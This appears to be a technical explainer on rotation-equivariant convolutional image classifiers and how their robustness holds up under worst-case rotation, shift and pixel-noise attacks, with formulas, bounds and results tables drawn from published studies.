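# Rotation-equivariant convolutional networks under worst-case spatial and pixel-level attacks

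## Rotation-equivariant networks and the attacks that test them

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by sliding small arrays of learned weights, called filters, across it and recording how strongly each patch matches. Because the same filter visits every position, shifting the image shifts the map of responses with it, and the network can recognise an object more or less wherever it sits in the frame. This does not hold for rotation, because a filter tuned to horizontal edges responds weakly to those edges once the image is turned on its side. Engineers usually deal with this by adding rotated copies of the images to the training set, a technique called data augmentation. In rotation-equivariant networks, developed since 2016, the designer instead ties the weights together so that rotating the input has a known effect on every layer.

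Rotation-equivariant networks do well on randomly rotated test images, and the papers that introduced them report mean accuracy on such images. An attacker instead searches for a rotation, a shift or a faint pixel pattern that makes a particular network get a particular photograph wrong, and needs to find only one. Most experiments that test these networks against such attacks date from 2018 to 2022, and their results depend heavily on which accuracy the experimenters measured and at which angles.

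### Groups, orbits and equivariance

Rotation-equivariant networks use the mathematical idea of a group. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) defines a group as a set of transformations in which applying any two in succession gives a transformation in the set, and every transformation has an inverse in the set. Shifts by whole pixels form a group. So do rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. For example, two 270-degree rotations make 540 degrees, which is the same as 180. This group is called C_4, and C_N is the group of N rotations spaced 360/N degrees apart. Combining the rotations in C_4 with pixel shifts gives the group p4, and adding mirror reflections gives p4m, but neither group contains a 10-degree rotation.

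Applying every member of a group to one image produces the image's orbit. Under C_4, a 2×2 image with the brightness values 1 to 4 has an orbit of four images, each a quarter turn anticlockwise from the one before:

```
1 2      2 4      4 3      3 1
3 4      1 3      2 1      4 2
```

Now let f be a function that computes features from an image x. It is equivariant to the group if, for every member g and every image x,

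f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x),

where ρ(g) is a matrix that depends on g but not on x. Transforming the image and then computing features gives the same result as computing features first and transforming them by ρ(g). The matrices must also combine as the transformations do, so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) changes nothing and f(gx) = f(x).

The small image shows both properties. A filter that subtracts the bottom row from the top row gives 1 + 2 − 3 − 4 = −4 on the first image. The same filter turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives −2, 4 and 2, so the list of features is (−4, −2, 4, 2). On the second image the four filters give (2, −4, −2, 4), which is the same list with each number moved one place to the right and the last moved to the front. The list is therefore equivariant, and ρ(g) for a quarter turn is this cyclic shift. The maximum is invariant because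 the largest entry is 4 for every image in the orbit.

A classifier needs rotation invariance only at its output. Cohen and Welling warn against imposing it in earlier layers, because features that do not encode orientation cannot be used to determine whether an object's parts are arranged correctly.

### How a p4 convolution works

An ordinary convolution layer is equivariant to translations but not to rotations. Cohen and Welling show that rotating the image gives the same output as applying the oppositely rotated filter to the original image and then rotating the result. The original image's feature maps therefore include an unrotated version of this output only if the network happens to have learned the oppositely rotated filter too. Their G-CNN, whose layers are equivariant to a chosen group of transformations, supplies the rotated copies of each filter by construction when that group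 includes rotations.

In the first layer of a p4 network, the program makes four copies of each filter, one for each quarter turn. This is exact, since a quarter turn of a square array only rearranges its entries. It then slides all four across the image, which yields four response maps per filter instead of one. In symbols, with x the image, ψ the filter and y running over the pixels,

(x ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ_y x(y) ψ(g⁻¹y).

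The only difference from an ordinary convolution is that g ranges over shifts combined with quarter turns. Rotating the image by a quarter turn rotates each of the four maps and moves it to the next orientation slot, as happened with the four numbers above.

From the second layer on, the input already carries four orientation maps per feature, so each filter has four planes to match them. To turn such a filter, the program rotates every plane and also moves the planes one slot along. The sum then runs over the whole group G instead of the pixels:

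(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ_{h∈G} f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h).

Equivariance follows from one substitution. Transforming the input by u replaces f(h) with f(u⁻¹h). Substituting uh for h then turns the sum into Σ f(h) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h), which is the original output evaluated at u⁻¹g, or the original output transformed by u. The substitution is valid when u belongs to the group, because uh then runs through the same set as h. For a 10-degree rotation it does not, so the proof does not apply.

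Nonlinear functions that act on each value separately preserve the pattern, so the network can stack as many of these layers as an ordinary network has. It then takes the maximum or the mean over the four orientations, and then over positions, to get an output that quarter turns don't change. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) uses this design in a deeper architecture. Its feature channels come in groups of four for p4 or eight for p4m, and a final group-pooling layer makes the classification invariant.

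The gains from rotation equivariance are all in mean accuracy. On rotated MNIST, a set of 62,000 handwritten digits turned to random angles, Cohen and Welling cut the test error from 5.03% to 2.28% with a p4 network that had about the same number of parameters. A variant that pooled over orientations after every layer had an error of 3.21%, which supports their warning about early invariance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, one baseline's error fell from 9.44% to 8.84% with p4 and to 7.59% with p4m, although the objects mostly stand upright.

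A coding tutorial from the software company Posit, built on material from a 2022 University of Amsterdam course, separates the effect of the architecture from that of rotated training data by training two small networks on upright digits only and testing them at random angles from 0 to 360 degrees. The ordinary network classified 44.8% of the rotated digits correctly and the C_4 network 85.5%, down from 96.7% on its upright training digits. Some of that drop is unavoidable because an upside-down 6 looks much like a 9, and a network whose output doesn't change under half turns has little left to distinguish them.

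### Steerable and harmonic filters

No rearrangement of entries turns a 5×5 filter by 10 degrees. The designer could interpolate between entries, but on an array that small the interpolation errors can be severe. Weiler, Hamprecht and Storath (2017), in *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs*, avoid the problem by building each filter from a fixed set of patterns that have an exact formula for rotation. In polar coordinates (r, φ) these circular harmonics are

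ψ_k(r, φ) = τ(r) e^{ikφ},

a ring-shaped profile τ multiplied by a wave that oscillates k times on its way round the centre. Rotating such a pattern by an angle θ only multiplies it by the complex number e^{−ikθ}. A learned filter is a weighted sum of harmonics, so to rotate it the program multiplies each weight by the matching factor, adds up the patterns and takes the real part. The learned weights themselves stay the same at every angle.

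This lets designers choose the number of orientations. A steerable network for C_16 has sixteen rotated copies of each filter, 22.5 degrees apart, and combines them by the same group convolution. On rotated MNIST, Weiler and colleagues found that the error fell as they added orientations and levelled off at around 12 to 16. Their tuned network with 16 orientations reached an error of 0.88%, or 0.71% when they added rotated training images, compared with 2.28% for the p4 network.

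Harmonic Networks drop the list of orientations altogether. Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2016), in *Harmonic Networks*, restrict every filter to a single circular harmonic of order m, with a learned radial profile and a learned phase offset. If the patch under the filter turns by θ, the response becomes

e^{imθ} × (the response to the unturned patch).

The magnitude of this complex number is the same at every angle, and its phase shows how far the patch has turned. When one layer feeds another, their orders add, so the designer keeps responses of different order in separate streams. The designer also arranges the filters so that the orders along every path to the output sum to zero, which makes the output invariant. Nonlinearities may act on a response's magnitude but not on its phase. The network is equivariant to rotation by any angle with a finite amount of computation. It reached a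 1.69% error on rotated MNIST.

*Beyond classification* (2026) still rates Harmonic Networks a good benchmark for equivariant architectures, but adds that their performance depends heavily on the number of rings and the rotation order, which the designer sets in advance.

Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, later brought these designs under one rule. If features entering a layer transform by ρ_in and features leaving it should transform by ρ_out, the filter k must satisfy

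k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g⁻¹)

for every g in the group and every point x of the plane. They solved this equation for C_N, for continuous rotation and for the versions of both with reflections, and released the solutions as a software library that makes such layers easy to drop into existing networks.

The formulas hold on a continuous plane, but a digital image is a grid of squares. Weiler and Cesa point out that quarter turns and the matching reflections are the only rotations and reflections that map the pixel grid onto itself, so equivariance to any finer group is approximate. The deviations can be small. When Worrall and colleagues rotated the input to one of their layers, they measured a nearly flat response with slight periodic ripples, which they attributed to imperfect smoothing before sampling. Mean test error does not measure how much such ripples matter when an attacker searches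 intermediate angles for the worst case.

### Two kinds of attack

A spatial attack moves the picture without repainting it. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe it with three numbers: an angle θ and two shifts, δu and δv. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

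A moved pixel rarely lands exactly on the pixel grid, so the program interpolates between neighbouring pixels, and it fills the empty corners with black. The attacker looks for the shifts δu and δv and the rotation angle θ that maximise L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y). Here T(x; δu, δv, θ) is the transformed image, y is its correct label, and L is the network's loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. In a grid-search attack, the attacker fixes a list of values for each parameter, tries every combination and keeps one that causes an error. Smooth warps, which displace different parts of the image by different amounts, need many more parameters and other search methods.

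An L-infinity attack leaves the geometry alone and changes the brightness values, each by at most a small amount ε. The perturbed image x′ must satisfy |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i. Trying all combinations is hopeless here, since a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Instead the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which indicates for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it makes the prediction worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one full step in that direction:

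x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such faint changes do so much damage. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, the method gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15%.

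FGSM is quick and crude. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that its designers built it for speed and not to find the best perturbation, and that repeating smaller steps gives better results. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. With step size α, each round computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y))),

where Π moves any pixel that has strayed too far back to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how far one can trust the outcome. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The argument needs gradients that point somewhere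 useful. Under gradient masking they mislead the attack, and a weak network can pass for a robust one.

### Average case, worst case and success rate

Let there be n test images and a finite set S of transformations that includes leaving the image alone. Write c(x, t) = 1 if the network labels the transformed image t(x) correctly, and 0 if it does not. Then

average-case accuracy = (1 / (n·|S|)) Σₓ Σₜ c(x, t)

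worst-case accuracy = (1 / n) Σₓ minₜ c(x, t).

An image counts towards the worst-case figure only if the network gets it right under every transformation in S. The attack success rate looks at the same events from the attacker's side. Among the images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, it is the share for which the attacker finds an error:

attack success rate = 1 − (worst-case accuracy / accuracy on unchanged images).

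Some researchers divide by all images instead, which gives 1 − worst-case accuracy, a somewhat higher number. Published rates can be compared directly only if they use the same denominator.

If a network is tested on every image at 360 angles, one degree apart, and misclassifies each image at 36 of them, its average-case accuracy is 90%. Its worst-case accuracy is 0%, because an image then counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every angle. A second network that misclassifies one image in ten at every angle, and the rest at none, scores 90% on both measures, so average accuracy under random test rotations cannot distinguish the two networks.

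A measured worst-case accuracy is also only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy over the whole attack range, because the search can miss errors. A full grid search finds every error among the transformations on the grid but can miss errors between grid points. PGD can miss errors anywhere in its range, so its failure to find one does not prove that there is none.

### What the attacks do to ordinary networks

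Engstrom and colleagues measured the gap for networks without built-in rotation symmetry. They used standard residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size (3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet). Their grid combined 31 angles, spaced 2 degrees apart, with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts, for a total of 775 combinations per image.

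They compared this full grid with three tests that need less computation. One applies a single random transformation, which estimates average-case accuracy. The worst-of-10 attack draws ten transformations at random and keeps the most damaging. The first-order attack starts from a random angle and random shifts, then follows the gradient of the loss for 200 steps. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly by networks with standard training and by networks trained on random rotations and shifts from the same range.

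| Test | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, augmented | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 92.6 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| One random transformation | 60.9 | 90.9 | 63.4 | 68.6 |
| First-order attack | 62.7 | 85.9 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Worst of 10 | 20.1 | 79.9 | 47.8 | 50.6 |
| Full grid | 2.8 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 32.9 |

The standard CIFAR-10 network classified 60.9% of images correctly after a random transformation, but only 2.8% under all 775 transformations, which is an attack success rate of 97% by the formula above. Trying ten random transformations per image, which requires access only to the network's outputs, reduced accuracy to 20.1%. If every image had the same 39% chance of being misclassified on each try, fewer than 1% would have been classified correctly on all ten, so vulnerability varied a great deal between images. The experiments also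 showed this variation directly. Most images were misclassified under only a few transformations, while a sizeable minority were misclassified under 20% or more of the grid.

Testing only random transformations would have overstated how robust augmented models were on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, training on random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under a random transformation from 63.4% to 68.6%, but worst-case accuracy over the full grid rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on unchanged images fell by ten points. The same training helped much more on CIFAR-10, where it raised grid accuracy to 58.9%, but accuracy under a random transformation was still 32 points higher.

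The gradient attack had the weakest result in the table, with 200 steps doing about as much damage to the standard networks as one random draw. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images and found a jagged surface with many low peaks, where an uphill search soon gets stuck. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but wide flat regions with no slope to follow. The angles that fooled an ImageNet network were also scattered between angles that it classified correctly. For L-infinity noise, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that different starting points led to peaks of similar height. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the jaggedness hurts gradient search so much because there are so few dimensions. Having only three parameters also makes exhaustive search practical, since a grid of 775 points is enough to cover them, while a comparable grid over 3,072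 pixel values would be far too large to search.

Neither lost pixels nor a general fragility to attack explains the collapse. Rotation pushes the corners of an image out of the frame, which can remove part of the object. But when the experimenters trained new networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep every original pixel, grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% for the standard CIFAR-10 network and 15.4% for the ImageNet network. Resistance to pixel noise did not solve the problem either, since a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks kept only 6.0% accuracy under grid search. When the experimenters combined pixel noise with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

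Training against something closer to the worst case did help. For each training image, the experimenters drew ten transformations and trained on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times the usual computation. Grid accuracy rose to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet, while accuracy on unchanged images hardly fell. With their best settings and a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies of each test image, they reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

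Engstrom and colleagues conjectured that worst-case spatial robustness would need changes to the architecture as well as to the training. Rotation-equivariant networks are the obvious candidate, but the grid of attack angles Engstrom and colleagues used is an awkward test for the simplest of them, the p4 networks, which are equivariant only to rotations by multiples of 90°. The only such multiple among the grid's 31 angles is zero.

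## What an exact symmetry guarantees between its own angles

A p4 network with an exactly invariant output gives an image and its quarter turns the same scores. This also constrains its scores at every other angle, because any rotation is a rotation of less than a quarter turn followed by some number of quarter turns. For example, turning a photograph by 130 degrees is the same as turning it by 40 degrees and then by 90.

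### The reduction to 45 degrees either way

Write the angle as 90k + φ, where k is a whole number and φ lies between −45 and 45 degrees. If R_θ stands for rotation by θ and f for the classifier, then

f(R_{90k+φ} x) = f(R_{90k} R_φ x) = f(R_φ x).

The second equality is the network's invariance, which holds for every input, including the tilted image R_φ x. The first equality holds for pixels as well as for the continuous plane, because adding a quarter turn to the angle leaves the set of interpolation points unchanged. The program that rotates the image therefore computes the same brightness values and stores them in different places. The argument also covers shifts if the attacker may shift the image equally far in all four directions, since a quarter turn only swaps those directions.

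An exactly p4-invariant classifier gives an image the same label after any 90-degree rotation, so if it misclassifies a photograph at 20 degrees, it gives the same wrong label at 110, 200 and 290 degrees. Its worst-case accuracy over all angles therefore equals its worst-case accuracy over −45 to 45 degrees, so a search in one-degree steps needs 90 tests per image instead of 360.

The same reduction applies to average-case accuracy and explains why quarter-turn symmetry raises it so much. Suppose an ordinary network trained on upright images classifies 90% of images correctly at each angle within 45 degrees of upright and 40% at every other angle. Its average over the full circle is 52.5%. A p4 network with the same accuracy near upright averages 90%, because its symmetry makes its accuracy repeat every 90 degrees. The two networks could still be equally vulnerable to an attacker who stays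 within 45 degrees of upright.

Exact p4 invariance guarantees nothing about an attack limited to rotations of 10 or 30 degrees either way, because no two angles in such a range are a quarter turn apart. A perfectly p4-invariant network could produce any pattern of right and wrong answers between −30 and 30 degrees. If a p4 network withstands small rotations better than an ordinary one, the cause must be something other than the guarantee, such as the filters it learned.

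For C_N, the attack range must span at least 360/N degrees to contain two angles that the symmetry connects. A range of ±30 degrees is wide enough when N is at least 6, and a range of ±10 degrees only when N is at least 18. The spacing of the tested angles also matters. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles spaced 2 degrees apart. No two of these differ by a multiple of 22.5 degrees, so the grid contains no pair that a C_16 network must treat alike. It contains several such pairs for a C_12 network, including 0 and 30 degrees.

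### How large the score gap has to be

The symmetry can still help between group angles if the network's scores change slowly as the image rotates. Let m(θ) be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score when the image is rotated θ degrees from upright. The classification is correct as long as m(θ) is positive. Suppose that rotating the image changes m(θ) by at most K per degree.

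The angles in C_N are 360/N degrees apart, so every angle lies within 180/N degrees of one of them. At the group angles exact invariance keeps the gap at m(0). Moving from there to any other angle costs at most K for each degree, which gives

m(θ) ≥ m(0) − 180K/N.

The prediction therefore holds at every angle if m(0) > 180K/N.

Suppose K = 0.1 and an image has a gap of 3. For N = 4, the threshold is 45 × 0.1 = 4.5, so the bound does not rule out a gap of −1.5 halfway between two quarter turns. For N = 16, the threshold is 11.25 × 0.1 = 1.125, so the gap never drops below 1.875 and no rotation can change the label. If the attacker can turn the image by at most *a* degrees either way, the threshold is K times the smaller of *a* and 180/N. The table gives the gap an image needs for K = 0.1.

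| Network | Up to 10° either way | Up to 30° either way | All angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation symmetry | 1.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| C_4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| C_16 | 1.0 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

The C_4 network needs exactly the same gap as the ordinary one until the attack rotates the image by more than 45 degrees. The C_16 network needs a smaller gap than the ordinary one once the rotation exceeds 11.25 degrees.

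The bound depends on K, which the symmetry does not limit. The gap could rise and fall by any amount every 22.5 degrees, and the network would still be exactly C_16-invariant. Adding orientations shortens the distance to the nearest group angle but may produce a network whose scores change faster. K is also hard to establish, because it must cover the steepest change anywhere on the circle, and an estimate from a finite set of angles can miss it. The jagged loss surfaces that Engstrom and colleagues plotted suggest that K is large for ordinary photograph classifiers. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so an image that fails it may still be safe.

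Researchers in image restoration have derived bounds with a similar structure. *Rotation Equivariant Proximal Operator for Deep Unfolding Methods in Image Restoration* (2023) bounds the equivariance error of a whole multi-layer network at arbitrary angles, to its authors' knowledge for the first time. This error is the difference between the network's output for a rotated image and its rotated output for the original image. The bound depends mainly on the pixel spacing and the number of orientations, and *A Regularization-Guided Equivariant Approach for Image Restoration* (2025) notes that the bound reaches zero only with infinitely small pixels and infinitely many orientations. These theorems limit the size of the error, but even a small error can flip a classifier's label if its top two scores are nearly tied.

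Networks for panoramic images that replace each rotation at a point on the sphere with the nearest member of C_N also leave an angle of at most 180/N degrees uncorrected. *Gauge-Equivariant Attention for Rotation-Stable 360° Scene Understanding* (2026) measured this leftover angle for 500 random rotations at each of 642 points, and all 321,000 values were within this limit for N = 2, 4 and 6.

### Why finer groups are only approximate on pixels

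The bound for C_16 assumed that the network's scores are exactly equal at all 16 group angles. On a square grid, only the quarter turns can satisfy that. One reason is that rotating an image by any other angle requires interpolating its pixels. *REViT* (2026) attributes the equivariance errors of an image transformer with eight built-in orientations to the interpolation needed for 45-degree rotations.

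An image that is black except for one pixel of brightness 1, directly to the right of the centre, shows how much this changes. A quarter turn anticlockwise moves that pixel directly above the centre without changing its brightness. A 45-degree turn with bilinear interpolation (a weighted average of the four nearest pixels) spreads the light over three pixels with brightness 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. A second 45-degree turn should complete the quarter turn, but it leaves the pixel above the centre with a brightness of only 0.38. Interpolated 45-degree rotations therefore do not combine as the members of C_8 should, and no choice of network weights can fix that.

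Rotation also pushes the corners of an image out of the frame. A square image loses about 17% of its area this way at 45 degrees, and a network can use the black triangles that replace the corners as a cue to the angle. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) addressed this in its MNIST tests by blacking out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, during both training and testing.

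The filters also have to fit on a grid, so the program samples even steerable filters at only a few points before using them. A 3×3 filter has only eight entries around its centre, 45 degrees apart. At those points, a wave with seven oscillations per circle takes the same values as a wave with one oscillation running the other way. The program then multiplies the seven-oscillation wave's weight by the factor for seven oscillations, which is wrong for the pattern on the grid. This confusion of a high frequency with a lower one is called aliasing. Weiler and Cesa reduce it by discarding the highest-frequency waves, and they discard more of them on the small inner rings, which have fewer samples. For their CIFAR networks with eight orientations, they also replaced 3×3 filters with 5×5 ones.

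*GC-LIF* (2026) measured the relative equivariance error in the first layers of a spiking network, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. With 1, 2 or 4 orientations the error was about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is rounding error. With 8 orientations it was 0.160 for steerable filters and 0.242 for filters rotated by interpolation, and with 16 it was 0.192 and 0.379. Rotating the test images accounted for less than a tenth of the error at 8 and 16 orientations. Steerable filters reduced the error by a factor of 1.5 to 2, but it was still far from zero and grew between 8 and 16 orientations.

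The score-gap bound needs a correction for this. If the gap at a group angle can differ from m(0) by up to ε, an image is safe only when

m(0) > 180K/N + ε.

Going from C_4 to C_16 makes the first term four times smaller for the same K, but it adds an error ε that a well-built C_4 network doesn't have. The *GC-LIF* figures don't give ε directly because they describe early-layer features, and later layers may shrink or magnify the error before it reaches the class scores.

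One source of error in steerable layers is that the program approximates the harmonic transform on a grid. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) shows that this error shrinks in inverse proportion to the grid's resolution with linear interpolation, but that a finer grid doesn't reduce it with nearest-neighbour interpolation.

### Aliasing inside the network

Even with a perfectly rotated image and perfect filters, the network would not be exactly equivariant at intermediate angles, because the nonlinear functions between layers also cause aliasing. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) traces this effect through the frequencies in a feature map. A map 32 pixels wide can represent waves of up to 16 cycles across its width. Squaring a wave of 12 cycles produces one of 24 cycles, which on 32 samples looks the same as a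 wave of 8 cycles with the opposite sign of frequency. Other nonlinear functions, including the usual one that sets negative values to zero, also create high frequencies.

Such a misread wave also appears to move in the wrong direction. If the image shifts slightly to the right, the wave appears to shift a third as far to the left. Rotation causes similar mismatches because it rarely moves parts of the picture by a whole number of pixels. A quarter turn avoids these mismatches because it only rearranges the values. Downsampling layers, which shrink a feature map to save computation, also cause aliasing, since halving the map's width halves the highest frequency it can hold.

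Gruver and colleagues measured the combined effect with a Lie derivative, which is the rate at which a function breaks a symmetry as a continuous transformation begins. For rotation of a feature map it is

d/dθ [ R_{−θ} f(R_θ x) ] at θ = 0.

The formula rotates the image by θ, applies the network and rotates the resulting map back. If the network is equivariant, the result does not depend on θ and the derivative is zero. Class scores have no orientation, so they are not rotated back, and the derivative is the rate at which they change as the image starts to rotate. This rate is closely related to K, but Gruver and colleagues square it and average over images at their original orientation, whereas the score-gap bound requires the steepest change on a particular image at any angle.

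The derivative obeys the chain rule, so a network's total equivariance error can be split into contributions from each layer. In ordinary convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinearities. Each layer's share of the error in a standard 50-layer residual network was almost the same under rotation as under translation, although the network was designed with only translation symmetry. Across 410 pretrained image classifiers, the outputs of more accurate models changed less under very small rotations, and at equal accuracy convolutional networks were no more stable than transformers. None of these networks had built-in rotation symmetry, so the result shows how much stability training can produce by itself. The models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less equivariant on medical images unlike their training data.

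Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, object that Gruver and colleagues' measure assumes rotating an image only rotates its feature map, whereas in a steerable network the channels also mix. When they tested steerable networks at every half degree, that measure detected equivariance in none of them, including one built for continuous rotation. Their alternative compares which images the network treats as similar before and after the rotation. It does not require knowing how the channels mix, and it found the zeros at the expected angles. A perfect score on it is necessary for equivariance but does not prove it. The objection concerns hidden layers. An attacker needs to change the class scores, and in an invariant network rotation does not mix those.

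### How pooling breaks even quarter turns

Quarter turns are exact only if every layer treats the four sides of the image alike, and pooling layers often don't. A pooling layer slides a window across the feature map in steps and keeps one value from each position, such as the largest. It starts in the top left corner, and if the last step does not fit, it ignores the pixels left over at the right or bottom edge.

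One row of five numbers is enough to show the consequence. With windows of two and steps of two, the row 1 2 3 4 5 gives the maxima 2 and 4, and the layer never looks at the 5. Reversing the row, as a half turn would, gives 5 4 3 2 1, with maxima 5 and 3. An equivariant layer would have returned 4 and 2. Edixhoven and colleagues prove that, for a square map i pixels wide, a layer with window size k and step s is exact under quarter turns only if

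(i − k) mod s = 0,

that is, only if the windows fit without a remainder. The same condition applies to convolutions that move in steps of more than one pixel.

A one-pixel difference in image width can therefore determine whether a p4 network's invariance is guaranteed. In one experiment, a small p4 network with three-pixel windows and steps of two pixels learned to distinguish a 32×32 image from its own quarter turn perfectly, which should be impossible for an invariant network. At 33×33 pixels, where the windows fit the image, the same architecture could not tell the two apart.

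Networks also learn to exploit the flaw without being specifically trained to do so. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a p4 version of an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet and tracked its equivariance error. In the network's last stage, the error rose during training and ended higher than it had been with random weights. They report the same tendency for tissue images, where orientation is arbitrary and breaking the symmetry has no obvious benefit.

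The table compares exact and approximate p4 networks, which differ from each other only in input size, with ordinary networks. Each cell gives the accuracy on the standard test images, followed by the average accuracy over the four quarter turns of those images.

| Dataset | p4, exact | p4, approximate | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4 / 93.4 | 94.8 / 79.2 | 93.2 / 52.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.3 / 72.3 | 75.0 / 58.8 | 70.1 / 38.6 |
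| ImageNet | 72.6 / 72.6 | 72.5 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 48.1 |

For the exact networks, upright and average accuracy are identical, as invariance requires, and worst-case accuracy over the four quarter turns must also be the same. For the other networks, the averages give only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If the approximate CIFAR-10 network scores 94.8% upright and 79.2% on average, its mean over the other three orientations is about 74%, and its worst-case accuracy over all four cannot exceed that. The same calculation gives a bound of 39% for the ordinary network. The approximate network was the most accurate of the three on upright CIFAR images, so a designer who checks only standard test accuracy would choose it even though it does not guarantee invariance.

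Training on rotated data also hides the difference. On rotated MNIST, exact and approximate p4 networks trained on rotated digits had nearly the same accuracy, 96.9%. When the training digits were all upright, the exact network did clearly better on rotated ones. A further test rotated the training digits by random angles centred on 45 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, so most angles fell between 0 and 90 degrees. The exact network was then almost equally accurate at every angle, because training covered the angles within one quarter turn and the symmetry extended the result to the other three. The other networks did markedly worse at angles missing from the training data.

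The easiest repair is to choose an input size that fits, but layers can also be redesigned so that the size matters less. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) builds downsampling layers that are exactly equivariant to translations, then extends them to other groups. *PreCM* (2024) uses padding to free equivariant convolutions from strict limits on image and filter size. *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing* (2025) takes the filtering that removes excess frequencies before downsampling, previously developed mainly for translations, and extends it to finite groups. These methods make a network's behaviour more reliable at its group angles, but they don't limit K between those angles.

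### Average error as orientations are added

Steerable networks become more accurate on average as they use more orientations. Weiler and Cesa tested otherwise similar networks with about the same number of parameters on rotated MNIST, and repeated every experiment at least six times. They trained all the networks, including the ordinary one, on randomly rotated digits.

| Network | Largest distance to a group angle | Mean test error |
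|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 180° | 2.87% |
| C_2 | 90° | 1.32% |
| C_4 | 45° | 1.02% |
| C_6 | 30° | 0.89% |
| C_8 | 22.5° | 0.84% |
| C_12 | 15° | 0.80% |
| C_16 | 11.25° | 0.82% |
| C_20 | 9° | 0.83% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few orientations, and beyond 8 to 12 the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. *Dense Steerable Filter CNNs for Exploiting Rotational Symmetry in Histology Images* (2020) obtained nearly the same figures with its own implementation, 0.82% for C_8 and 0.81% for C_12. All the networks had seen rotated digits in training and could learn the intermediate angles from them, so the gain could level off even if the intervals between group angles still matter to an attacker.

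Continuous rotation symmetry leaves no gaps between angles on the ideal plane, yet networks with this symmetry did worse. Versions modelled on Harmonic Networks had errors of about 1.4%, and the best continuous design reached 1.01%, about the same as C_4. The choice of nonlinearity partly explains this. *Adaptive Sampling for Continuous Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (2024) notes that functions acting only on a feature's magnitude cannot capture its direction. The best continuous networks instead used learned gates, which scale each feature up or down depending on other features.

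A network can also reach a low average error without built-in symmetry. Gruver and colleagues started with a large transformer that had no rotation symmetry and had been pretrained on other images, then fine-tuned it on rotated MNIST. Its error was 1.14%, half that of Cohen and Welling's original p4 network but above the 0.68% of Weiler and Cesa's best steerable model.

On photographs, the accuracy gains often come from networks that do not guarantee the same output when the photograph is rotated. Weiler and Cesa lowered the CIFAR-10 error from 3.87% to 3.20% with a network that used C_8 in its first block of layers, C_4 in the second and no rotation symmetry in the third. They chose this design because edges occur at every angle while whole objects mostly stand upright. The early layers are equivariant, but the last block can respond differently to an upright and a turned object, so the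 reduction to a smaller range of angles does not apply to the network's output.

Weiler and colleagues came closer to measuring what happens between group angles. They trained a C_16 network on upright digits and plotted its test error against the angle of the test digits. With perfect symmetry the curve would repeat every 22.5 degrees, but it deviated from this pattern, which they attributed to the sampling of digital images. Adding quarter-turned copies to the training set made no difference, as expected for a network that already classifies them the same way. But each point on the curve is an average over images at one angle, so the curve does not determine worst-case accuracy.

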